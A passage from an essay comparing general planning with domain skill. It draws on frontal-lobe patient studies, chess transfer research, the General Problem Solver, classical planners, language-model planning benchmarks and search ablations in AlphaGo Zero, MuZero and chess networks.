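The second experiment, with 21 patients and 25 healthy people, included the Hotel Task, a descendant of the Six Elements Test. People have fifteen minutes to sample several jobs that a hotel might need done, such as making up bills and sorting coins, when any one of them could fill the whole time. Fluid intelligence did not fully explain the patients' deficits on this task, or their deficits in interpreting proverbs and in recognising when a character in a story has said something tactless. The researchers linked the deficits it left unexplained to damage in the right anterior frontal cortex, though with so few patients the location is tentative. *The role of Area 10 (BA10) in human multitasking* supports that location, because it found that patients with more damage in the right lateral part of area 10 did worse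 at multitasking. Only patients with frontal damage elsewhere did worse than healthy people on a general screening test of executive function.

So Duncan's objection holds for card sorting, the standard laboratory test of the executive, but not for the task most like the errands that began the dispute. Studies disagree, however, about which other tests it holds for. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that frontal patients scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people in fluid intelligence but 1.30 below them in verbal fluency. The difference in fluency remained after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, which contradicts the claim that fluid intelligence explains it entirely. A difference also remained on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

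Statistical control also has a weakness that testing more patients would not fix. Solving a series of unfamiliar puzzles against the clock takes some executive ability, such as giving up on one approach and trying another, so controlling for the puzzle score removes part of the deficit that the researchers want to measure. Because the card-sorting deficit disappeared under this control, we can conclude that the two tests have something in common, but not whether it is intelligence or executive control. The deficit on the Hotel Task is more informative because it remained after the control, but it may not come from damage to one special faculty. A long, open-ended task draws on many abilities, and damage to any of several could impair performance.

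Evidence from the location of injuries is similarly mixed. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, gave the Culture Fair test to 80 patients with damage in various parts of the cortex. Patients with more damage within the multiple-demand network scored lower, even after allowing for the total size of the injury. Shallice and Cipolotti object that among the 44 patients with purely frontal damage, the relationship was no longer significant after allowing for damage outside the network. That weakens Duncan's case for the frontal lobes but does not refute it. With 44 patients, it is hard to separate the effects of damage inside and outside the network, because both tend to increase with the size of the injury.

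### What damage to an adult brain leaves open

If Shallice and Burgess were entirely right that their patients had lost only an organising ability, then that ability depends on partly different tissue from language, perception and the rest. But this would not show that either could have developed without the other. The patients learned to read, count and shop over decades in which their frontal lobes were working, so those skills may have needed the organising ability to develop even though they survived its loss.

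In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of sixteen months. People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly but can still explain what they should have done. These two could not explain it, although their basic mental abilities were normal. They seem never to have acquired the social knowledge that adult patients retain. Two cases are weak evidence for a general claim, but they suggest that the executive helps to build some of the skills it later manages.

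Frontal damage may also spare some of the brain structures involved in planning. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that planning involves many structures, including ones that serve navigation and learning. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, hippocampal cells that normally represent its current location fire in sequences that run ahead along each possible path. The rat often then takes a path that matches one of these sequences. The hippocampus is also important for the rat's map of the maze, so the brain may carry out part of its search in the same tissue that supplies its world model. Frontal patients are therefore evidence that supervision is separate from skill, but not that planning in the strict sense can be separated from knowledge of the world.

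### Skill without general ability

Savants, people with one outstanding skill and low general ability, come closer to answering the developmental question, because their skill developed without the general ability. *The Mind of a Savant* (1995), by Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli, describes Christopher, who could read and communicate in fifteen or more languages but scored far below average on non-verbal intelligence tests and could not look after himself. His case shows that a person can acquire a great deal of complicated knowledge with little general problem-solving ability. It is not evidence that a general organiser can develop without any skills to organise, and I know of no human case that is.

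It is easier to find adults who lose one skill, even one as central as grammar, but keep their general reasoning. Shallice and Cipolotti cite a study of three people with severe damage to their grammar, two of whom made almost no mistakes in some kinds of arithmetic. They could subtract three-figure numbers even when the answer was negative. Subtraction depends on the order of the numbers much as the meaning of a sentence depends on the order of its words.

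Chess is a milder example than either, since people without brain injuries can also be better at chess than at everything else. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues, 2016) combined the available studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning. This means that about 6% of the variation in one goes with variation in the other, a share found by squaring the correlation. The correlation was 0.32 in samples of young players and 0.11 among adults, where the share falls to about 1%. The adult figure may be lower partly because weak reasoners give up chess early, which leaves less variation among those who continue. Practice and accumulated knowledge of chess probably explain much of the rest of the difference. Whatever the reasons, planning in chess depends less on general ability than Hofstadter's argument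 implies.

If chess trained a planning ability that works outside the game, children who learned it should improve at other tasks. Enthusiasts have often claimed that chess produces this kind of transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. In *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (2016), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies with more than 5,000 pupils. Those who took chess lessons did better than the others by about a third of a standard deviation overall, with differences of 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading.

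Sala and Gobet doubted their own result because none of the studies had an ideal design, in which pupils are randomly assigned to chess, ordinary lessons or some other new activity. Without the other new activity as a comparison, the gain might come from the novelty of the lessons or the attention of an enthusiastic teacher. In 2016, John Jerrim and colleagues reported better evidence from a randomised trial of about 4,000 pupils in 100 English primary schools. They found no effect on mathematics a year after the chess lessons ended. Sala and Gobet later reviewed studies of chess, music and memory training, and found that better-designed studies tended to show smaller benefits.

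These results are evidence against the idea that learning to plan in chess gives people a planning ability they can use elsewhere. They do not rule out that the children already had such an ability. A ten-year-old who begins chess can already think "if I do this, she will do that" about a quarrel or a game of tag. The lessons may teach her only which positions are worth reaching and which replies to fear, and neither helps in a mathematics test.

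## General planners without knowledge, from the General Problem Solver to language models

Chess lessons do not seem to give children a planning ability that works outside chess. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, working with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, took nearly the opposite approach. They wrote a program that could plan but relied on other people to supply the subject, and named it the General Problem Solver, or GPS. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gives an early account of it. GPS was the first program to keep its knowledge of a problem separate from its strategy for solving problems, and it remains the most literal attempt to build planning separately from skills.

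### Reducing differences

GPS worked by means-ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal and picked out a difference. It then looked in a table for an operator, meaning an action or a rule, that reduced differences of that kind. If the operator could be applied, GPS applied it and compared again. If the operator required something that was missing, getting it became a subgoal, which GPS worked on by the same method.

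A programmer who wanted GPS to organise the chess club's tournament might write this table:

| Difference | Operator that reduces it | What the operator requires |
|---|---|---|
| The players do not know where to come | Send letters | An address |
| There is no address | Book a hall | A deposit |
| There is no deposit | Ask the treasurer | Nothing |

Starting from the first line, the program would select the letters, find that they need an address, select the booking, find that it needs a deposit, and reach the treasurer. It would then carry out the three steps in reverse order. This very simple procedure can work out that the hall has to be booked before the letters, which the four perfect narrow programs the club bought could not do, but only because the programmer wrote down that letters need an address.

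The real runs were in more orderly subjects. In one, GPS had to turn the logical formula R ∧ (¬P → Q), which means "R, and if not P then Q", into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, which means "Q or P, and R". It had a list of rules for rewriting formulas. The successful steps were these:

1. The two halves are in the wrong order. A rule allows the program to swap the sides of an "and", which gives (¬P → Q) ∧ R.
2. The left half contains an "if" where the target has an "or". Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", which gives (P ∨ Q) ∧ R.
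3. P and Q are in the wrong order. Swapping them gives (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, which is the target.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a reference page on theories of learning, shows the end of this run. The program had set up sixteen goals and subgoals by the time it finished, for a problem that a logic student solves in three lines.

GPS could also solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which one moves a stack of discs between pegs, but it never solved a real-world problem. The table shows which operators reduce a difference but not whether using them leads to a solution. The tournament table has one operator on each line. If each line had five, and each operator required something that five others could provide, a chain of twelve subgoals could run in 5¹² different ways, about 244 million. Before GPS could start on a new kind of problem, people also had to define its objects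 and operators, write a procedure for comparing two objects, rank the differences by difficulty and fill in the table, and for many problems nobody knew how to do this.

### One program for any domain

According to Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, programs of the 1960s and 1970s tended to fail on cases their programmers had not foreseen, and by the 1980s the field had reached an impasse. Many researchers stopped writing programs for vaguely defined problems and turned to exact mathematical ones. One result was the solver, a program that accepts any problem of a certain mathematical form and computes the answer. A planner is a solver for problems about reaching goals.

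The simplest kind, a classical planner, is designed for problems in which a single agent acts, every action has one certain result and nothing is hidden. In the formula from the first section, each sequence of actions then leads to one outcome with probability 1, and the value of an outcome is 1 if it meets the goal and 0 otherwise. The user describes the problem in two files, written in a standard notation called the Planning Domain Definition Language. The domain file lists the relations that can hold between objects and the possible actions, with each action's preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what becomes true or false after it). The task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

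Blocksworld, the field's traditional exercise, needs only one action in its simplest version. To move a block from one place to another:

- **Preconditions:** the block has nothing on top of it, and the destination is either the table or a block with nothing on top of it.
- **Effects:** the block is on the destination and no longer where it was. Whatever was under it is now clear, and the destination, unless it is the table, is not.

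Suppose block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that takes the two halves of the goal one at a time has to undo one half to achieve the other. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, A is then under both blocks, and B has to come off again before the planner can reach A. The shortest plan interleaves the two halves by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

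Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so a program can simply try everything. Ten blocks have about 59 million, and a useful planner must therefore have some way of telling which moves look promising. Deep Blue relied on an evaluation function that its designers wrote for chess alone. Planners get their estimates from the description itself. They solve a simplified problem in which actions make things true but never make anything false, so that a block which was once clear stays clear and a block can be in two places at once. This problem is easy, and the number of steps it takes is a rough estimate of the distance to the real goal. For the three legal first moves, it gives:

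| First move | Estimated steps left | Actual steps left |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 2 | 2 |
| C onto B | 3 | 3 |
| B onto C | 3 | 4 |

The estimate for the last move is too low because, in the simplified problem, B still counts as being on C after B has moved away. But the estimate is good enough to pick the right move, and the planner computed it without any code specific to blocks.

Goldfeder and colleagues argued that only a specialist can search efficiently, because it can exploit the structure of its own domain. That argument applies only partly to classical planners, since they extract some of the structure from whatever description they receive. Geffner gives another example, an algorithm that keeps a state only if some fact is true there for the first time in the search. A slightly stronger version, which looks for new pairs of facts, finds the shortest way to put any named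 block on any other, however many blocks there are. Planning remains intractable in the worst case, and goals with many parts are harder than single ones, but the problems that people have written down are often much easier than the worst case.

The same planners have therefore worked in unrelated domains, which shows that at least search carries over from one domain to another. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, list ground traffic at airports, the flow of oil products through pipelines, pictures taken by a NASA satellite and the synthesis of molecules.

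### Planners need a model

Classical planners can even solve some problems that violate their assumptions, if someone rewrites the problems for them. In a game Geffner describes, an agent looks for gold on a grid with hidden pits and a monster. It can sense only a breeze next to a pit, a stench next to the monster and something shiny in the square that holds the gold. A classical planner cannot represent uncertainty, so researchers let it treat looking as an action whose result it can choose, and it plans as if each look will turn out well. The agent follows the plan until it observes something different, then adds the observation to the description and plans again. This method reliably solves grids of 15 by 15 squares. It is guaranteed to succeed only on certain problems, which must have no dead ends, meaning mistakes that the agent cannot undo. The club's secretary could plan the same way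 only until she signs the contract for the hall, because she cannot undo that.

Geffner contrasts solvers with learners, which are programs that acquire a skill from data or experience. On Atari video games, a planner and a learner called DQN did about equally well. DQN played very fast, but only after a lot of training. The planner needed no training but had to compute before each move, for about half a second in one version. Geffner concludes that solvers are general in a way that learners cannot be, because a learner can deal with a new problem only after experience of related ones.

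The planner could look ahead because the game's own software gave it the exact result of each button press. Outside computer games, someone has to write or learn a model that predicts the results of actions. Geffner described learning such a model from experience, and learning which variables a problem has, as open challenges. He also noted that the physical and social world does not come divided into problems.

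### Language models take the planners' test

A language model contains a large store of loosely organised knowledge about actions and their consequences, which GPS lacked, but for some time it seemed to have no general method for planning. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of tests in which language models had to produce plans that a program could check. The models of the time failed most of the Blocksworld problems, although a classical planner solves problems of that size almost instantly.

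The researchers also disguised the problems by replacing the names of actions and objects, so that "unstack" might become "feast". The rules stayed the same, and a classical planner produces the same plan either way. The language models did far worse on the disguised problems, which suggested they had been relying on what they had read about blocks. In 2024 the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It did much better than the earlier models on both versions but still did worse on the disguised one.

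Corrêa and colleagues gave newer models a harder test. They took eight domains from a 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a separate program checked every step of its plan. For comparison, the researchers ran LAMA, a strong classical planner, for up to thirty minutes per task. They also made a disguised version of the tasks by replacing all the names with random strings.

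| | Tasks solved, of 360 | Tasks solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

With ordinary names, GPT-5 and LAMA did equally well overall but were good at different things. LAMA solved more tasks than any language model in most of the domains, including 34 of 45 in one about planetary rovers, where GPT-5 solved 14. GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where LAMA solved 15. In this domain, an agent walks to a gate, picking up spanners on the way, and uses them to tighten nuts. It can't turn back, and each spanner works only once. LAMA probably struggled because its estimates assume that nothing ever becomes false. Under that assumption, a used spanner is still usable, so one looks like enough for all the nuts. A person reading the rules sees at once that the agent should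 pick up every spanner. The language models seem to have done something similar, and they hardly needed the names, since GPT-5 still solved 38 of the disguised Spanner tasks.

Language models have since done even better. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, while the best classical planner in the comparison solved 234. Gemini solved 231 when the names in the tasks were disguised.

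These results count against part of Geffner's contrast. He had argued that neural networks accept only inputs of a fixed size, so a network could not imitate a planner even within Blocksworld, where the number of blocks has no limit. Language models accept texts of very different lengths, and several of the plans they wrote in 2025 had more than 500 correct steps. Learners can now do general planning from a written description, although they use far more computing power than the planner LAMA. LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while Corrêa and colleagues say that running DeepSeek R1 takes more than 1,000 gigabytes.

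### What disguised names can and cannot reveal

New names would not affect a system that planned without using knowledge of the subject, just as they don't affect LAMA. With new names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek R1 about two fifths fewer. So part of their apparent planning depended on knowing what trucks, sandwiches and elevators are like. People also plan this way, as the secretary does when she knows that a hall needs chairs without deriving it from a list of preconditions.

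However, the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much they relied on it, because random strings are also harder to copy and keep track of. Even a human planner who understood the rules perfectly would make more slips with blocks called "xq7vd" and "xv7qd", so the drop would overstate the reliance. Consistent with this, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote much longer reasoning on the disguised tasks while solving almost as many. Its total also combines losses and gains. With disguised names, it solved fewer sandwich-making and elevator tasks, but it rose from 21 to 28 in Blocksworld and from 30 to 39 in Spanner. Familiar names may sometimes prompt a familiar but wrong routine, though with a single attempt per task some of these changes could be luck.

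The drop can also understate how much a model relies on knowledge of the domain. Blocksworld under random names still has the structure of Blocksworld, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some of the disguised domains. A model that recognises a domain can use strategies it has read about. Gemini's loss of only 14 tasks out of 245 therefore doesn't establish that it plans without such knowledge. A better test would use newly invented domains whose rules resemble nothing in the literature.

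### One part proposes and another checks

In a 2024 position paper, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, including Valmeekam, argued from the early failures that language models cannot plan but can help with planning if engineers pair them with programs that can tell a good plan from a bad one. The claim that language models cannot plan now looks too strong, but the paper's design, LLM-Modulo (LLM stands for "large language model"), does not depend on it. The model proposes a plan, and one or more checkers, called critics, test it. If a critic rejects the plan, the software sends the model the reason and asks again, until a proposal passes every critic or the attempts run out.

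Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, applied the loop to 300 chess puzzles in which the player must force checkmate in one, two or three moves, giving 600 positions in all. One critic checked whether the proposed move was legal. The other used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to check whether the move brought checkmate closer. Each model had up to ten tries per position. Tang also gave the models ten tries without any feedback and counted a success if any of them was right. Two of the models had no special chess training, and two were versions of ChessGPT, which other researchers had trained on chess games and writing about chess. The percentages are positions in which the model found a correct move:

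| Model | One try | Ten tries | Ten tries with critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA | 0.7% | 3.8% | 12.1% |
| RedPajama | 1.2% | 2.0% | 21.2% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 27.9% | 58.7% | 33.8% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 21.3% | 38.0% | 29.6% |

Tang's summary compares RedPajama's 1.2% with its 21.2%, but some of that difference comes from having ten tries. The fair baseline is its 2.0% with ten plain tries, which still leaves a tenfold gain. RedPajama produced at least one legal move in 51% of positions with ten plain tries and in 95% with critics.

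The gain probably has little to do with planning. When a critic rejects a move, its message lists the legal alternatives, 32 in one of Tang's examples and 50 in another. Someone who knew nothing about chess and picked nine different moves at random would find the one correct move 28% of the time from a list of 32 and 18% of the time from a list of 50. RedPajama's 21.2% lies between the two, so the critics may have supplied nearly everything and the model little more than guesses.

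The ChessGPT models did better with ten tries on their own than with the same number of tries and help from the critics. Tang suggests that training on chess had already given the models part of the critics' knowledge. The training may also have left them less able to use written feedback. Either way, two competent parts combined badly, much as abilities do in Armstrong's toy model.

Chess is an odd application of this design, because Stockfish can solve all the puzzles without help. The design makes more sense where checking a plan is much easier than finding one. To check a thousand-step Blocksworld plan, a program only has to confirm at each step that the block is free to move, while the planner may have had to choose among more sequences than any computer could list. A language model with such a checker will never deliver an invalid plan, but it may fail to deliver any plan at all. Engineers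 can build the proposer and the checker separately and replace either one, so in this sense the two are attachable. But the checker needs an exact statement of the rules, which again raises the question of who writes it.

### Who writes the description

Perhaps a person could describe a problem in ordinary words, a language model could translate them into a formal description, and a classical planner could do the searching. This would meet the main objection to general planners since GPS, that people do the hard part before the program starts. Bo Liu and colleagues proposed a version called LLM+P in 2023, in which the model writes the file that describes the task but a person still writes the one that describes the actions. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) cites later, more ambitious work on extracting actions from written procedures, translating requests into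 formal goals, and inferring what actions do from the feedback that follows them.

A mistake in the description is more dangerous than a mistake in a plan. If a model writes the Blocksworld domain but leaves out the rule that a block must have nothing on top of it before it can move, the planner will return two steps for the problem with C on A: put B on C, then take A from the bottom of the pile and put it on B. This meets the goal of having A on B and B on C, but C is still on A, so the blocks rest on one another in a circle. A checker that uses the same description will approve the plan.

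Planetarium, a benchmark from 2025, checks for this kind of error by comparing the problem a model has written with a correct version. Models wrote problems a planner could solve far more often than problems that matched the text. This is a serious weakness because the planner gives no warning of a mismatch. Models have since improved a great deal at producing plans from correct descriptions, as the planning results show, but writing the description is a different task.

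Feedback from the world can repair some errors. A robot that tries to pull A from under C will fail, and the model can then add the missing precondition. This works for blocks because a hundred failed attempts do no harm. But if a club discovers on the morning of its tournament that its description left out the caretaker's day off, it can correct the description only for next year.

Some omissions never cause a noticeable failure. If the description leaves out the local school's gymnasium, the planner will produce a valid plan that uses the expensive hall. A language model might well include the gymnasium, which is the best reason to use one here. It would do so because its training text covered schools, sports halls and clubs with small budgets. The system would then have a separate planner, as Newell, Shaw and Simon intended, but its usefulness would depend on the broad knowledge of the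 model that wrote the description.

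## Chess and Go networks with search and without it

Classical planners work out which moves look promising from a description written by people. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned which moves look promising by playing Go against itself. In Go, two players place stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. AlphaGo Zero's search and learned knowledge are separate parts, so its designers could switch off the search and measure how much weaker the program became. Other researchers have since found networks that play well without search, and some seem to look ahead anyway.

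### A search guided by a network

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues built the program around a neural network with two outputs. For any position, the network gives each move a probability, a first guess at how good the move is. It also gives the position a value between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win).

The program uses both outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search. This kind of search grows its tree unevenly, one position at a time, whereas Deep Blue examined all moves to a certain depth. Each round, called a simulation, starts from the position on the board and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not evaluated. The network evaluates this position, and the program adds it to the tree and updates the average value of each move that led there. Older versions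 of the method evaluated the new position by playing random moves to the end of the game, which explains the name "Monte Carlo".

At every step of a simulation, the program follows the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(*a*) + c × P(*a*) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(*a*)).

Q(*a*) is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through this move. P(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, N(*a*) is the number of simulations that have gone through it, and the total adds up N for all the moves available. The constant c determines how much the program explores. Suppose c is 2 and the program has run 100 simulations in a position with three moves:

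| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 79 | 0.40 | 2 × 0.6 × 10 / 80 = 0.15 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.30 | 2 × 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.30 | 2 × 0.1 × 10 / 3 = 0.67 | 0.37 |

The next simulation goes through B because the program has explored it much less than A, even though B's average is worse. Suppose it reaches a bad position, worth −0.5 to the player who is choosing. B's average then falls to (19 × 0.30 − 0.5) / 20 = 0.26 and its sum to 0.547, just below A's new sum of 0.551, so the following simulation goes through A.

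The visits also provide the training data. They now stand at 79, 20 and 2, or 78%, 20% and 2% of the total, whereas the network's first guess was 60%, 30% and 10%. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(*a*) log p(*a*),

plus a small penalty that discourages large weights. Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the value the network predicted, π(*a*) is a move's share of the visits and p(*a*) is the network's probability for it. The network thus learns to guess at once what the search found only after many simulations. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and that search supplies better targets. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, the year before.

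In the planning formula, the rules of Go are the world model and the network's value output is V. The search uses the network's move probabilities to determine which sequences it can skip. Goldfeder and colleagues argued that a usable search must contain this knowledge of what to skip. AlphaGo Zero's search does contain it, but in a separate network that engineers can detach.

### Removing the search

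Silver and colleagues later trained a larger network for forty days and entered it in a tournament both with the search and without it. Without the search, the program simply played the move to which the network gave the highest probability. The other players were earlier versions of AlphaGo:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
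| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program, although Elo predictions are unreliable at such large gaps. This comparison is a cleaner measurement than any brain injury provides, because neurologists cannot remove a patient's ability to plan, test her and then restore it.

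The 2,130 points do not include what the search contributed during training. The network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search, but it had learned from millions of games in which a search chose every move.

AlphaGo Zero started training in the opposite condition, with the rules and a complete search algorithm but a network of random numbers, and it played at random. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. So in Go, search helps very little without a trained network, while a trained network plays at roughly the level of AlphaGo Fan even without search. The 2,130-point gain from search therefore depends on the network already being well trained.

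The designers also trained four networks with different architectures on the same recorded games and attached each to the same search. A newer type of network raised the program's rating by over 600 points, and combining the two outputs in one network added about 600 more. So within one game, a planner can be attached to knowledge that was learned separately.

### A new network for each game

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the same group extended the method to chess and shogi and called the result AlphaZero. This first version reported 100 games against Stockfish at a fixed minute per move. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reported 1,000 games, with three hours for each player plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of them and lost 6. It examined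 about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so the network must have been guiding the search very well. AlphaZero also won 91% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

All three players shared one search algorithm, one network design and nearly all their settings. Adapting the method to another game takes far less manual work than adapting Deep Blue would have. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues list only the rules, the scoring, and the board's layout and symmetries as knowledge that someone would have to replace.

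However, the group trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, which took nine hours for chess, twelve for shogi and thirteen days for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, points out that a trained shogi network can't play Go well. The same search algorithm and training procedure therefore work for all three games, but each trained program plays only one of them well, just as Deep Blue played only chess. Training in chess doesn't help the program play Go, much as the children's chess lessons did not improve their mathematics.

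AlphaZero's search also needed the exact rules to compute the position each move would produce. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* with MuZero, which learns its world model. One part of MuZero turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a set of numbers. Another takes a hidden state and an imagined action and produces the next hidden state and any points the action would earn. A third computes move probabilities and a value from each hidden state, which the search uses.

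MuZero's training only requires a hidden state to lead to correct predictions of the points, the best action and the outcome, so the state need not resemble a real board. By Minsky's test, MuZero has a good model for exactly those three questions. This was enough to match AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceed it in Go. MuZero also beat the best previous method in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

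### When search helps

MuZero kept getting stronger at Go with more search time, but on Atari games the benefit was small and levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. It played Atari well even with a single simulation, which amounts to using the network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the network had internalised the benefits of the search.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, examined this by limiting MuZero's search to particular stages. They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, Go on a small board, simulated robots and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them. In the scores below, 0% is the level of an untrained network and 100% that of the full MuZero:

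| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it only compared single steps in training) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute the network's training targets | 68.5% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and also when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from using search in training. Search during testing made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the program must swing a two-jointed pendulum upright. Shallow search was nearly as good as deep search in most tasks, and agents trained with only two-step search did reasonably well even in Go and Sokoban. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments don't require much planning, so these averages may be a weaker guide to harder problems.

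They also replaced Monte Carlo tree search in trained agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action at each level before going deeper. Performance collapsed even when the game's own software supplied the exact consequences of every action, so errors in the world model were not the cause. MuZero's network had learned to estimate the value of situations that its usual search led to, and that search rarely tried moves the network rated poorly. Breadth-first search tried them all, and the network sometimes wrongly gave a bad move the highest value.

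AlphaGo Zero's search worked with several networks, but MuZero's networks did not work when breadth-first search replaced their usual search. The networks and the search had adapted to each other in training. A better replacement might have done less damage, since breadth-first search ignores the network's move probabilities. But Hamrick and colleagues expect the same problem with any planner that relies on the network's values without those probabilities, at least in tasks where rewards are rare.

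The best test of portability in this work used a simplified Pac-Man game. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then played in new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly at up to 125 simulations per move, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Searching with the exact model helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes.

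Hamrick and colleagues see a dilemma here. If the network's judgement does not carry over to a new situation, search cannot make up for it, and if it does carry over, the agent may not need a model to search with. This dilemma applies only to searches that stop before the end of the problem and rely on judgement from there. A search that can reach the end, as in Blocksworld with three blocks, needs no judgement, but in large problems every search has to stop early.

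A later DeepMind study, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), was more favourable to planning. It found that MuZero's planning helped with new levels of familiar video games, especially when combined with more varied training levels and extra training of its world model. These three things helped less reliably when a simulated robot arm faced new tasks. New levels of a familiar game are a mild test of portability, and the robot tasks are closer to what people mean when they call planning general.

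### Chess from a network alone

If a network can learn from the results of search, perhaps it can play well without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested this with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and had Stockfish estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position, about 15 billion estimates in all. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program scores each legal move and picks the best, without examining any sequence of moves. "Amortized" in the title means that the search is done in advance, here by Stockfish in nearly 8,900 days of computing time.

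The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It can't have memorised most of the solutions, because only 1.3% of the starting positions were in its training data. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

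Their tournament also repeated the AlphaGo Zero ablation in chess, with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method:

| Tournament Elo rating | Most probable move | Best value after one move | With search (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 440 to 693 rating points, depending on the engine and on how the network chose moves without search. This is much less than in Go, but the gains are not directly comparable because the search budgets differed and draws compress chess ratings. The new transformer was rated 2299, about the same as Leela using only its move probabilities. This was well below the 2711 that Stockfish scored with the time limit it had used to produce the training data.

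The program that played on Lichess also used some search. When it was winning easily, the network gave several moves nearly the same score and might choose a different way to win on each turn, so it sometimes never finished the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all five scored above 99%. The network could find a winning move in each position but had no memory of which plan it was following. Shallice and Burgess's patients had a similar problem on a larger scale.

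### Look-ahead inside the network

A network without a search program attached might still do something like a search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of this in the part of Leela that produces move probabilities. This network handles each of the 64 squares separately and passes information between them through 15 layers, so researchers can see which squares matter to a decision.

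Jenner and colleagues tested whether a chess network looks ahead by replacing its internal numbers for one square at a time with numbers from a slightly altered position. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Nothing has yet happened on h4 when the network is choosing the knight move, but if it is looking ahead, interfering with that square should damage its choice. On average, interfering with the square of the player's next move (h4 in this puzzle) lowered the network's chance of choosing the right move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the 61 squares not directly involved, the average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to only about 37%.

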